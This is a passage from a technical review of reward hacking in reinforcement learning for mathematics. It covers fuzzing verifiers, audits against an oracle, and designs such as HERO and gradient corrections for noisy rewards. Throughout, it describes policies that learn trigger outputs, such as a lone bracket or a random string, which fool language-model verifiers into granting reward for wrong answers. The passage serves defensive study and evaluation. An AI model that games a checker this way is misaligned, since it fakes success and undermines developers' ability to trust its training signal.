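A fixed list of 13 categories covers only the tricks that its designers thought of. Software engineers use a broader technique called fuzzing, in which a program generates many unusual inputs and records which ones make another program fail. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applied fuzzing to reward functions for mathematics, code and structured calls to software tools.

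The method starts from simple tasks with known answers. A generator alters the completions in set ways, such as adding a contradictory final answer, dropping the marker that identifies the final answer, or replacing a number with a nearby one. Ray runs two verifiers on each altered completion, one with deliberate bugs and one with stricter rules. The useful cases are those the buggy verifier accepts and the strict one rejects, because each points to a missing check.

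In ten runs with 120 wrong mathematics answers each, the buggy verifier accepted 83% of the wrong answers and the strict one accepted none. Neither result is much evidence of how real checkers perform, since Ray wrote the bugs, the strict rules and the test cases. The effects of the repairs are more informative. The buggy verifier took the first number it found as the answer, and requiring a marked final answer cut its false positives from 100 of 120 to 28. Adding a check for contradictory answers removed none of those 28, and tightening the numerical tolerance removed them all.

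Ray also replayed 100 mathematics cases through Math-Verify, which accepted all 40 correct answers and 10 of the 60 wrong ones. Those 10 mentioned the right value in prose without marking it as the final answer. Whether accepting them is a bug depends on what the developer wants, and code that extracts only boxed answers would avoid it. A stricter checker built on SymPy rejected those 10 and still accepted all 40 correct answers. The drop from 50 accepted cases to 40 therefore removed only wrong answers, although Ray presents it as a trade-off. The SymPy checker's real drawback was that it could parse only 76 of the cases, compared with Math-Verify's 90.

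Finally, Ray tested how easily a search could find such errors using only the rewards. In 94 of 100 trials, a search that drew completions from a fixed pool found one that the buggy mathematics verifier wrongly accepted, using at most two queries. A simple policy-gradient learner, which only chose among ready-made templates, reached an average reward of 0.97, while 17% of its answers were correct by the strict rules. When it was trained with the strict verifier instead, its average reward and its fraction of correct answers were both about 0.91. Ray didn't train a language model or test a model verifier, so these results show how the feedback loop works but not how fast a real policy would find an error.

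The same approach should work for a fallback, and it doesn't need a second verifier. Changing a correct answer's sign, adding one to it or dropping one of its components usually makes it wrong. The developer can then keep the altered answers that Math-Verify rejects, send them to the fallback and count how many it accepts. This would test the fallback on plausible wrong answers, which Huang and colleagues' probe leaves out.

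How much a clean result shows depends on the number of tests. If a verifier accepts none of *n* wrong answers of one kind, its true acceptance rate for that kind is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For Huang and colleagues' 471 answers per category, that limit is about 0.6%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 answers of each kind. Even that might not be enough for a long training run on problems the policy can't solve, because GRPO then reinforces any trigger the verifier accepts, however rarely.

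### Hardening the verifier with extra wrong answers

Once developers know what fools a verifier, they can train it on similar examples labelled as wrong. Zhao and colleagues generated such examples automatically. They took 20,000 questions from Multi-sub RM's training set, had GPT-4o-mini solve each one step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually restates the task and contains no answer. They labelled all 20,000 as wrong, added them to the original 160,000 examples, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the combined set to produce a new verifier, Master-RM.

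The table shows how often each version accepted the ten trivial responses. The average covers five benchmarks, and the worst case is the highest rate for any single response on any single benchmark.

| Verifier | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Multi-sub RM, trained on the original data | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B, with the extra wrong answers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

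Most of the improvement came from ordinary training on labelled answers. On the three mathematics benchmarks, Multi-sub RM already accepted 0.1% or less of the test responses on average, so the extra examples could barely lower the rate. On NaturalReasoning, they reduced the average from 5.2% to 0.7%. None of the ten test responses was in the training data, and the extra examples contained no lone punctuation marks, so the training also carried over to new inputs there. A larger version with 32 billion parameters did slightly worse than the small one, at 0.8% on average.

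There is little sign that training on more wrong answers made the verifier too strict. Master-RM-7B agreed with human judges about as well as Multi-sub RM, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 compared with 0.91. On Yan and colleagues' VerifyBench, it was half a point less accurate than Multi-sub RM on the standard set and two points more accurate on the hard set.

Zhao and colleagues' results come from fixed inputs, and Gupta and Joshi note that this kind of hardening has been tested only offline. They also describe *AdvJudge-Zero*, in which Li, Wu and Liu tried a related defence during training. Fine-tuning the judge on inputs that had fooled it reduced the average number of false positives in a GRPO run from 655 to 42 over ten seeds. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, so a few very bad runs accounted for much of the drop in the average. The hardened judges prevented all eight collapses that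 false positives had caused on two datasets, but newly found inputs can still fool hardened judges.

### What to measure during training

Tests run before training can't cover everything a policy might write, so a developer also has to check the verifier on the policy's current outputs. Developers usually do this by comparing the training reward with the verdicts of a trusted judge, or oracle, as in the xVerify run.

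It helps to record which of a hybrid verifier's two checks gave each reward. Suppose that in 1,000 outputs the exact-match checker accepts 470 answers and the language-model fallback accepts 20, one of them wrong. The policy then starts ending 10 of its wrong attempts with a trigger that the fallback always accepts. The training reward rises by only 0.01, which is easy to mistake for progress. But 11 of the fallback's 30 accepted answers are now wrong, so its share of wrong acceptances has risen from 5% to 37%.

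Most oracle checks should therefore go to answers that the fallback accepted, especially those in groups where the checker accepted nothing. A lone wrong acceptance in such a group gets an advantage of +2.65, and it comes from the kind of problem where triggers spread most easily. A small sample of the checker's acceptances can still reveal bad rules, such as a tolerance that accepts off-by-one answers, and a sample of rejected answers shows how many false negatives remain.

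Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint and did not separate the two sources. Some of their captions describe the oracle reward as the result of "combining with GPT-4o", which may mean that Math-Verify also ran first for that reward. If so, any wrong answer that Math-Verify accepted would count as correct in both rewards, and the gap between them could show only the fallback's errors.

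A developer can check for some warning signs without an oracle by tracking the fallback's share of all acceptances and listing the answers it accepts most often. If it accepts the same text, such as a lone bracket, on many problems with different reference answers, something is wrong, and the list would soon show it. Random strings would not appear on the list because each is different, but their length would stand out. The very short responses in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run would stand out too, and the policy's distance from the starting model also rose sharply in that run.

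### How many acceptances to check

Suppose 5% of the fallback's acceptances are wrong. The table shows what an error-free oracle would typically find in samples of different sizes, with a 95% Wilson confidence interval for each.

| Fallback acceptances checked | Errors found | 95% interval for the error share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 200 | 10 | 2.7% to 9.0% |
| 400 | 20 | 3.3% to 7.6% |
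| 1,000 | 50 | 3.8% to 6.5% |

A sample of 100 acceptances is too small to distinguish a 5% share from a 10% one. A sample of about 400 gives an interval of roughly two points either way, which seems precise enough for deciding whether to continue a run. It is also about enough to detect a rise from 5% to 10% between two checkpoints, which takes about 340 acceptances from each for an 80% chance of detection and a 5% risk of a false alarm.

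If the fallback accepts 2% of all outputs, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 20 of its acceptances. If 5% of its acceptances are wrong, there is a 36% chance that all 20 are correct. Collecting 400 acceptances by random sampling would mean sending about 20,000 outputs to the oracle, but a developer who has recorded the source of each reward can send just the 400. A run with 8,192 rollouts per step, like Huang and colleagues', would produce 400 in about three steps. A run with 256 rollouts per step would take nearly 80 steps, and the policy may change a good deal in that time.

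These calculations assume independent errors. Since errors on the same problem tend to cluster, the sample should include at most one acceptance per problem.

### Errors in the oracle

GPT-4o agreed closely with human judges on ordinary answers, but the audit focuses on unusual ones. In Zhao and colleagues' test, GPT-4o accepted 14.6% of the trivial responses on average, and it accepted one phrase as correct on 53.6% of a set of grade-school problems. If a policy finds a trigger that works on both the fallback and the oracle, the gap between their rewards will stay small while training fails. This didn't happen in Huang and colleagues' run with R1-Distill-Verifier, where the oracle reward correctly fell.

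The oracle, the more trusted judge used for an audit, can also be fooled. Gupta and Joshi describe this in a different setting, where policies were trained on open-ended tasks with judges that reason before scoring. The policies' outputs also fooled the oracle, winning 89.6% of its comparisons on a creative-writing test. Gupta and Joshi list hacking of the oracle as an open problem. They also cite a finding that nine frontier judges make such similar errors that they count as only about two independent votes, so using several oracles may help less than one would expect.

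An oracle can also raise false alarms. Let *e* be the true error share among the fallback's acceptances, *s* the share of wrong answers that the oracle catches, and *f* the share of correct answers that it wrongly marks as errors. The error share that the audit reports is then

$$x = e\,s + (1 - e)\,f$$

With *e* at 5%, *s* at 90% and *f* at 5%, the audit reports 9.25%. In a sample of 400, the oracle would mark 37 answers as wrong, and 19 of those would be correct. A person can read all 37 and remove the false alarms with little effort. Errors the oracle misses are harder to find. One way to estimate *s* is to mix known wrong answers into the sample, including nonsense like that in the probe, and count how many the oracle rejects. It also makes sense to choose an oracle from a different model family than the fallback and to run the same probe on it before training.

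### Using the oracle as part of the reward

An audit only detects a problem, so a developer might also want the oracle to supply some of the rewards. Egashira and colleagues tested this in their arithmetic experiments by alternating between a verifier with planted errors and a perfect one. When training would otherwise have reached a plateau, using the perfect verifier once every 10 steps mostly turned the plateau into a delay. With the trigger that caused training to collapse, the same schedule only slowed the collapse a little, and preventing it took the perfect verifier on every second step.

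The threshold fits the finding that policies didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. A trigger that always fools the faulty verifier earns a reward on 90% of steps if the oracle takes over on every tenth step, and on 50% if it takes over on every other step.

In most cases, alternating between the faulty verifier and the oracle didn't remove the trigger. The policy learned to include it in correct solutions, so the faulty verifier came to accept everything. The policy then learned only from the oracle, and a developer would spend compute on the faulty verifier's steps for no benefit. This outcome also requires a trigger that can appear alongside a right answer, such as a word in the reasoning. If the trigger were a lone bracket in place of the boxed answer, the policy would have to give it up to earn rewards on the oracle's steps.

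Using an oracle for rewards takes far more judgments than using one for audits. At 8,192 rollouts per step, an oracle that scored every second step of a 500-step run would make about 2 million judgments, while an audit of 400 acceptances every 50 steps would need 4,000. For most developers, the practical response to a bad audit is probably to stop the run, repair the verifier and restart from a checkpoint saved well before the error share rose, because a trigger can spread for many steps before it is common enough to notice.

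### A protocol for reporting

Gupta and Joshi found that published studies often leave out the details needed to compare verifiers, and they propose a list of what to report. These are the items that apply to training with reference answers:

| Topic | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Name, version, extraction settings and coverage; what the verifier judges and how much it may write; the grader for the final evaluation, separately |
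| Verifier errors | False-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training; results of adversarial probes; how often the verifier gives no valid verdict |
| Training | Oracle reward next to training reward; final and best checkpoints; variation across seeds; success within several attempts as well as one |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; comparisons with random rewards; benchmarks newer than the model; results by category |
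| Data | Checks of the reference answers; the verdicts and code |

Some existing results are hard to interpret partly because they omit items on the list, such as the Math-Verify settings or TinyV's false-positive rate. Huang and colleagues report more than most, including an oracle reward, an adversarial probe and accuracy curves that show the late collapse. But they report only one run per setting, with a single policy model, and their tables comparing policies across benchmarks give only each run's best checkpoint.

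For a hybrid verifier, a study should also report the fallback's error rates on the answers that reach it and the share of those answers that are correct. Regular audits would show when a problem began, which measuring only at the start and end can miss. The protocol also doesn't require the oracle's own error rates. Without them, a small gap between the two rewards could mean either that the verifier is sound or that the policy has learned to produce wrong answers that both judges accept.

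## Other ways to combine a symbolic check with a model's judgment

In the designs described so far, an answer that the fallback accepts gets the full reward, even if it is wrong. Other designs give the language model less power. It can rank answers within limits that the checker sets, measure the checker's errors without overturning its verdicts, keep learning from the checker during training, or judge only certain kinds of answer.

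### HERO: ranking answers inside fixed bands

HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization) uses a reward model instead of a yes-or-no fallback. A reward model takes the problem and the whole response, but not the reference answer, and returns a number. It is trained on pairs of responses to give the better one a higher number. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) used AceMath-7B-RM, a 7-billion-parameter reward model for mathematics.

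This model is a poor judge of correctness on its own. Tao and colleagues tested it on 750 responses to HardVerify-Math, Xu and colleagues' benchmark. If a score of 1 or more counts as acceptance, it accepts 91.7% of correct answers and 46.4% of wrong ones. Raising the threshold to 7 lowers these figures to 62.4% and 18.1%. By comparison, the Math-Verify function in verl accepted 68.4% of correct answers and no wrong ones. (Calling the Math-Verify library directly gave a recall of only 38.6%, another sign of how much its settings matter.)

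HERO therefore uses the score only to rank answers that received the same verdict from the checker. For each rollout with score *s*, it first computes the score's position among the rollouts in the group with the same verdict:

$$z = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \epsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The reward is then

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha z & \text{if the checker rejects the answer} \\ (1-\beta) + 2\beta z & \text{if the checker accepts it} \end{cases}$$

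When α and β are both 0.05, rejected answers score between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted answers score between 0.95 and 1.05. A rejected answer can't score higher than an accepted one as long as α + β is below 1.

### What happens to a correct answer that the checker rejected

In the inequality example from the first section, the checker accepts (2, 3) but rejects the equally correct 2 < x < 3, along with six wrong answers. Suppose the reward model ranks both correct responses above the wrong ones, scoring the correct ones 6 and 5 and the wrong ones 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 and −1.

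| Rollout | Score | HERO reward | Advantage with HERO | Advantage with rules alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3), accepted | 6 | 0.95 | +2.63 | +2.65 |
| 2 < x < 3, rejected | 5 | 0.05 | −0.22 | −0.38 |
| Best wrong answer | 4 | 0.03 | −0.27 | −0.38 |
| Worst wrong answer | −1 | −0.05 | −0.53 | −0.38 |

(The accepted answer is alone in its band, so it gets the band's lowest value whatever its score.)

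HERO reduces the penalty on the rejected correct answer but doesn't remove it. A fallback that accepted the answer would have given it +1.73. The same limit protects against triggers. If the second rollout contained a trigger that the reward model scored highly, the rollout would also get −0.22, and the policy would learn to avoid the trigger on this problem.

Wider bands weaken this protection. With α and β at 0.1, the highest-ranked rejected answer in this group gets −0.04, and at 0.2 it gets +0.34. The sign changes at about 0.11.

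When the checker rejects all eight answers, however, the width of the band makes no difference, because standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels α. If the eight scores are evenly spaced, the highest-ranked answer gets an advantage of +1.53 whether α is 0.05 or 0.0005. If that answer is correct, HERO recovers a useful signal that the rules would have lost, but if all eight are wrong, it reinforces whichever wrong answer the reward model scores highest. HERO favors some answers over others in nearly all groups with no correct answer, while the fallback in the earlier worked example would grant a reward in about 10% of them.

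The bands therefore limit the reward but not necessarily the size of the update. Without that division, as in Dr. GRPO, the top answer would get an advantage of only 0.05. Tao and colleagues say they trained with GRPO, but their description of HERO doesn't specify whether they kept the division, even though HERO's safety on unsolved problems depends on it.

### The weighting of hard prompts

HERO also multiplies the rewards by a weight that depends on how much the reward model's scores vary within the group:

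$$w = w_{\min} + \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{1 + e^{-k(\sigma - \bar\sigma)}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the group's scores and σ̄ is its running average over training. Tao and colleagues treat wide variation as a sign that a problem is hard and informative. With the values in their appendix (0.4, 3.0 and *k* = 6), a problem with average σ gets a weight of 1.7. A problem whose σ is 0.5 above average gets about 2.9, and one whose σ is 0.5 below gets about 0.5. The main text instead gives defaults of 0.5, 2.0 and 5.

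Every rollout in a group gets the same weight, so standard GRPO would cancel it, as it would α. Yet the average on easy-to-verify tests rose from 60.8 to 62.0 with the weighting, and the HardVerify-Math score rose from 69.4 to 73.2. The code may apply the weight after normalisation, which would fit the method's name, "variance-aware advantage reweighting", or it may not divide by the standard deviation. If it does divide, and applies the weight to the reward as in the formula, the gains must be noise.

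If the weight does take effect, it could speed up reward hacking. A single rollout that gets an extreme score because it contains a trigger would increase the variation in its group's scores, and HERO would then give that group more influence.

### HERO's results and the source of the gain

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three sets of 2,000 problems. They used GPT-4o to grade the hard-to-verify tests, which are HardVerify-Math and about 750 textbook questions. They used rules to grade the easy-to-verify tests, which are four mathematics benchmarks.

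| Training problems | Tests | Rules alone | Reward model alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Hard to verify | 57.1 | 54.6 | 66.3 |
| Easy to verify | Easy to verify | 58.3 | 56.4 | 62.0 |
| Hard to verify | Hard to verify | 54.2 | 53.7 | 56.5 |
| Hard to verify | Easy to verify | 47.4 | 55.1 | 56.8 |
| Mixed | Hard to verify | 58.9 | 54.0 | 64.1 |
| Mixed | Easy to verify | 56.1 | 55.1 | 58.8 |

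The best-known result, 66.3 against 57.1 and 54.6, comes from training on easy-to-verify problems, where the checker should rarely reject a correct answer. Recovering wrongly rejected answers therefore can't explain much of the 9.2-point lead over rules alone (57.1). With training on hard-to-verify problems, where recovering those answers should matter most, the lead on the same tests is only 2.3 points.

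A more likely source is the extra ranking, especially among rejected answers. In a test on the easy-to-verify training set, ranking only the accepted answers raised the HardVerify-Math score from 62.2 to 65.2. Ranking only the rejected ones raised it to 68.4, and ranking both raised it to 73.2. This ranking lets the policy learn from groups in which every answer gets the same verdict.

Some of the improvement is clearly real. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) added training curves to the conference version of the paper. After 300 steps, the rules accepted about 75% to 78% of the HERO policy's training answers, compared with 63% for the policy trained on rules alone. The reward model does not affect that measure. The two MATH-500 curves are less convincing because they start 3.6 points apart, even though both runs began from the same model.

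The hard-to-verify training set probably mixes problems whose answers are awkward to check with problems that are just difficult to solve. Tao and colleagues filled it with problems for which a generated solution had failed the checker, and a solution can fail simply because it is wrong.

HERO's lead is smaller over a model verifier. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judging the answers, the policy scored 62.5 on the hard-to-verify tests after training on easy-to-verify problems, 3.8 points below HERO, and 63.3 after training on the mixed set, 0.8 points below. With another policy, OctoThinker-8B, HERO also scored higher on average than rules alone on these tests, by 2.3 to 6.8 points. A reward model with 72 billion parameters brought no clear benefit over the one with 7 billion.

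### When the reward model has too much influence

Tao and colleagues also trained policies with the reward model alone, without any bands, and some of these runs collapsed. In training on the hard-to-verify problems, the average score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and nearly zero by step 150. In training on the mixed set, accuracy reached about 80% at step 100 but was close to zero at step 150. Training stayed stable on two sets of easily verified problems.

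The scores for the reward model alone in the table above must therefore come from checkpoints saved before the collapse. The reward-model-only results on the four easy-to-verify benchmarks are also identical for the hard-to-verify and mixed training sets, which looks like a copying error.

Adding the two signals together without bands worked badly, though no collapse was reported. Tao and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for the rules, and the HardVerify-Math score stayed between 60.2 and 61.4, compared with 73.2 for HERO. If they added raw scores, the reward model could override the rules even at a weight of 0.1, which would explain the low results. A 10-point difference between the reward model's scores for two responses would contribute 1 point, more than the 0.9 points for a correct answer.

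Widening HERO's own bands gradually lowered its HardVerify-Math score when the training problems were easy to verify, from 73.2 to 69.8 and then 68.6 as α and β rose from 0.05 to 0.1 and 0.2. On the mixed set, 0.1 worked best.

The published HERO curves don't show whether the bands prevented reward hacking, even though the same reward model ruined a policy when used alone. The curves come from training on easy-to-verify problems, where training with the reward model alone was also stable. Curves from the hard-to-verify set would be a better test of the bands. Tao and colleagues warn that a policy may still exploit biases in the score.

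### Correcting the gradient for average error rates

Cai and colleagues use a language model, TinyV, to estimate how often the checker rejects correct answers. They send TinyV a random 10% of the rejected answers. If the checker accepts 470 answers and rejects 530, about 53 go to TinyV. If TinyV judges 3 of them correct, the estimate is 3/0.1 = 30 false negatives, or 30/(470 + 30) = 6% of correct answers. They smooth the estimate from step to step with a running average.

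The correction starts from the average observed reward $\tilde r$ for an answer whose true reward is $r^*$:

$$E[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*$$

Solving for the true reward gives the backward correction:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}$$

With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, an accepted answer gets a reward of 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. A correct answer then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. The correction requires knowing both error rates. The denominator is 1 minus their sum, so if the sum is close to 1, the corrected rewards vary widely.

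The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. It multiplies each rollout's contribution to the gradient by a weight:

$$w = \begin{cases} \rho^- & \text{if the checker accepts the answer} \\ \rho^- - 1 & \text{if the checker rejects it} \end{cases}$$

With a false-negative rate of 20%, the weights are +0.2 for accepted answers and −0.8 for rejected ones. A correct answer's average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, so the update has no direct effect on its probability. A wrong answer, accepted 10% of the time in this example, averages 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, so the update makes it less likely. Because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1, making wrong answers less likely makes correct ones more likely.

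To see why this gives the right direction, let *G* be the direction in which the model's parameters must move to make a rollout more likely. The average of *G* over all rollouts is zero, again because the probabilities add up to 1. The average over wrong rollouts, weighted by how often they occur, is therefore the exact opposite of the average over correct ones, which is the true gradient. The expected update is

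$$E[wG] = -(1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,E[(1-r^*)G] = (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,E[r^*G]$$

This is the true gradient multiplied by J, the reward gap.

### Why the corrections change less than they seem to

Under the theory of random errors, the gradient from the uncorrected reward already points in the right direction on average, and the errors only shrink it. The forward weight is the observed reward minus the constant 1 − ρ⁻, so it gives the same expected gradient. The forward correction changes how much individual updates vary, and the backward correction also restores the gradient's size.

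Standard GRPO would cancel both corrections, because it subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore pass the corrected values to the training step without that normalisation. For the backward correction, they subtract the average corrected value of the other rollouts in the group. This removes ρ⁺ and leaves only the division by J, which acts much like a higher learning rate.

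The forward correction makes a larger practical difference. When the checker rejects all eight answers, standard GRPO makes no update, but the forward correction gives every rollout a weight of −0.8. Comparing it with standard GRPO therefore tests the estimated error rate and the missing normalisation together. A run with the same formula and an arbitrary constant would separate their effects. Cai and colleagues ran a similar test, giving the method false-negative rates between 10% and 30% when the true rate was 20%. The results hardly changed, which suggests that the estimate itself matters little.

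### Results with artificial and real errors

Cai and colleagues report that both corrections worked nearly as well as training with clean rewards when they added artificial errors at rates of 10% and 20%. They also tested a false-positive rate of 20% for all answer formats, with a false-negative rate of 5% for some formats and 45% for others. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% on six benchmarks before training. Uncorrected training lowered this to 17.6%, while the backward correction raised it to 31.2% and the forward correction to 31.9%.

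Uncorrected training did surprisingly large damage, including to abilities unrelated to mathematics. In a separate test with Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%, and either correction prevented the loss. Errors that only shrink the gradient shouldn't cause this damage, so the uncorrected runs were probably unstable for other reasons, which would inflate the apparent benefit of the corrections.

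The runs with a real symbolic checker are more informative. The table gives average accuracy on the six benchmarks with one attempt per problem. "Appeals" means that TinyV could overturn the rejections in the 10% sample, without any correction to the gradient.

| Policy | Rules alone | Language-model judge alone | Rules with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
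| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over rules alone, about as much as the full fallbacks gained in the runs by Huang and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues. The gain also appeared on a Llama model. But with eight attempts per problem, the corrected policy beat rules alone for only two of the four models.

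Appeals alone did worse than rules alone for three of the four models. This cascade covered only a tenth of the rejections, so it could recover few false negatives, and it treated identical answers differently depending on which ones it sampled. The result doesn't show that a full cascade would also do worse, but it gives some reason to doubt TinyV as a source of rewards.

The estimated false-negative rates also look doubtful. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Cai and colleagues report that 9.3% of rollouts in the corrected run went to TinyV, which overturned 27% of those rejections. If they sampled 10% of rejections, the checker must have rejected about 93% of all rollouts. On average, the estimate would then be that it wrongly rejected roughly 78% of correct answers. The checker only compares numbers and fractions, so its true false-negative rate could be high, but 78% is hard to believe. TinyV's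 own false positives may have inflated the estimate.

### Why an average correction doesn't stop a trigger

Each correction gives one value to every accepted answer and another to every rejected one. If a policy finds an incorrect output that the verifier always accepts, any formula of this kind gives that output the same value as an accepted correct answer.

Suppose the false-negative rate is 6% and false positives are negligible at first. The forward weights are +0.06 for accepted answers and −0.94 for rejected ones. Correct answers then average 0, ordinary wrong answers average −0.94, and a trigger that always works gets +0.06. The policy therefore gains slightly more from using the trigger than from solving the problem, just as it would without the correction.

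This breaks the derivation's assumption that errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. Cai and colleagues show that the leftover bias is the covariance between *w* and *G* among answers with the same true reward. This covariance is zero when errors are random, but a trigger makes the verdict depend on the text that the update reinforces. They recommend combining the correction with a hardened verifier in such cases. Their format-dependent test doesn't cover this problem, because wrong answers had the same 20% chance of being accepted in every format.

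The design does have a safety advantage if TinyV only supplies the estimate, because an answer that TinyV wrongly accepts then earns no reward and can at most distort the weights for all answers. But Cai and colleagues write in one appendix that TinyV's verdicts serve only to estimate the rate, and in another that the verdicts also restore rewards. If the verdicts do restore rewards, a trigger that always makes TinyV accept a wrong answer would earn a reward about 10% of the time under this sampling scheme. Under standard GRPO, that would be enough for the trigger to spread on problems the policy never solves.

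### Updating the verifier during training

If the verifier stays fixed, the policy can learn to exploit its mistakes over the course of training. Cooper (August 2025) updates the verifier during training and bases its labels on the answers that the rules accept. These labels are reliable because the rules rarely accept a wrong answer.

Negative examples are harder to obtain. In the earlier example, the checker rejected 530 answers, of which 30 were correct. If a developer labelled all 530 as wrong, the verifier would learn to reject answers like the 30 correct ones, which it is supposed to recover. The positive examples wouldn't correct this, because they contain only forms that the rules already accept. Safer negatives include altered copies of accepted answers, like those suggested earlier for fuzzing, and rejected answers that a stronger judge also rejects.

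Altered answers alone wouldn't teach the verifier to reject a lone bracket or a random string, so the update also needs examples of what the policy currently writes. In a run with 8,192 rollouts per step, a trigger in 1% of outputs would supply about 80 examples per step, so the verifier could learn to reject it before it appeared in most outputs. The policy could then find another trigger. Changing the verifier also changes what the training reward measures, so a developer would need a fixed oracle to tell whether the policy is improving.

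The closest evidence is the hardening experiment in *AdvJudge-Zero*. It supports training on known failures but doesn't show whether labels from a symbolic checker would be good enough.

### Restricting what reaches the fallback

A simpler option is to call the fallback only when the rules can't be expected to handle the answer. The developer should base this decision on the reference answer, because the policy can't change it. If the decision depended on whether the policy's answer contained words, for example, the policy could learn to add words to trigger the fallback.

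A developer could use only rules when the reference answer is a plain number, and allow the language-model fallback for expressions, sets and text. In the two printed examples of Huang and colleagues' exploited verifier, the reference answers were 0.3 and 2039191, so neither the bracket nor the random string would have reached the fallback. The policy could still have earned rewards for them on other problems, but the lack of reward on plain-number problems would have discouraged such answers. This restriction would also reject some correct answers in unusual forms, such as a number written out in words.

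Another restriction is to require that the code can parse the answer. This would block responses with no final answer and probably most brackets and random strings. It would also block many correct answers written in words, so a developer could require parsing only when the reference answer is a mathematical expression.

Restricting which answers go to the fallback doesn't make it more accurate on the ones it still judges. Tao and colleagues show a problem whose reference answer is a list of at least eight triples. The policy gave only four of them. All three symbolic checkers correctly rejected the answer, but OpenAI's o3 model accepted it. Long lists are a natural candidate for a fallback because rules often mishandle them, but a rule that compares them as sets, ignoring order, would be safer than asking a model.

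Huang and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and Cai and colleagues didn't test such restrictions in their training runs, so the benefits described here are untested predictions.

### The designs compared

| Design | Correct answers recovered | Wrong answers admitted | Extra cost | Tested against an exploiting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cascade | About half to 86% of those the rules reject, on ordinary mathematics | Any that the fallback accepts, at full reward | A model call for every rejection; 6% to 26% more training time | Yes; the policy exploited one of four fallbacks in Huang and colleagues' runs |
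| HERO | None fully; raises their rank among rejected answers | None at full reward, but it can reinforce wrong answers when the rules reject the whole group | A reward-model score for every rollout | Only partly; the reward model failed alone, but HERO's published curves don't cover the same data |
| Cai and colleagues' correction | None individually, or up to a tenth if appeals restore rewards | None from the model, or about a tenth of those it would accept | About 8,000 TinyV calls in a run | No |
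| Verifier updated during training | Depends on the labels; bad negatives would reduce it | Fewer, if the updates keep up with the policy | The cascade's cost plus verifier training | A related defence worked in *AdvJudge-Zero* |
| Restricted fallback | Only those in the permitted categories | Fewer than the plain cascade | Less than the plain cascade | Not in the runs by Huang, Xu or Cai and colleagues |

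Neither Tao and colleagues nor Cai and colleagues compared their method with a cascade that sends every rejection to a strong fallback. A direct comparison would involve training the same policy with each design on the problems where it learned to exploit R1-Distill-Verifier. Training would need to run well past 450 steps, when the exploit appeared.
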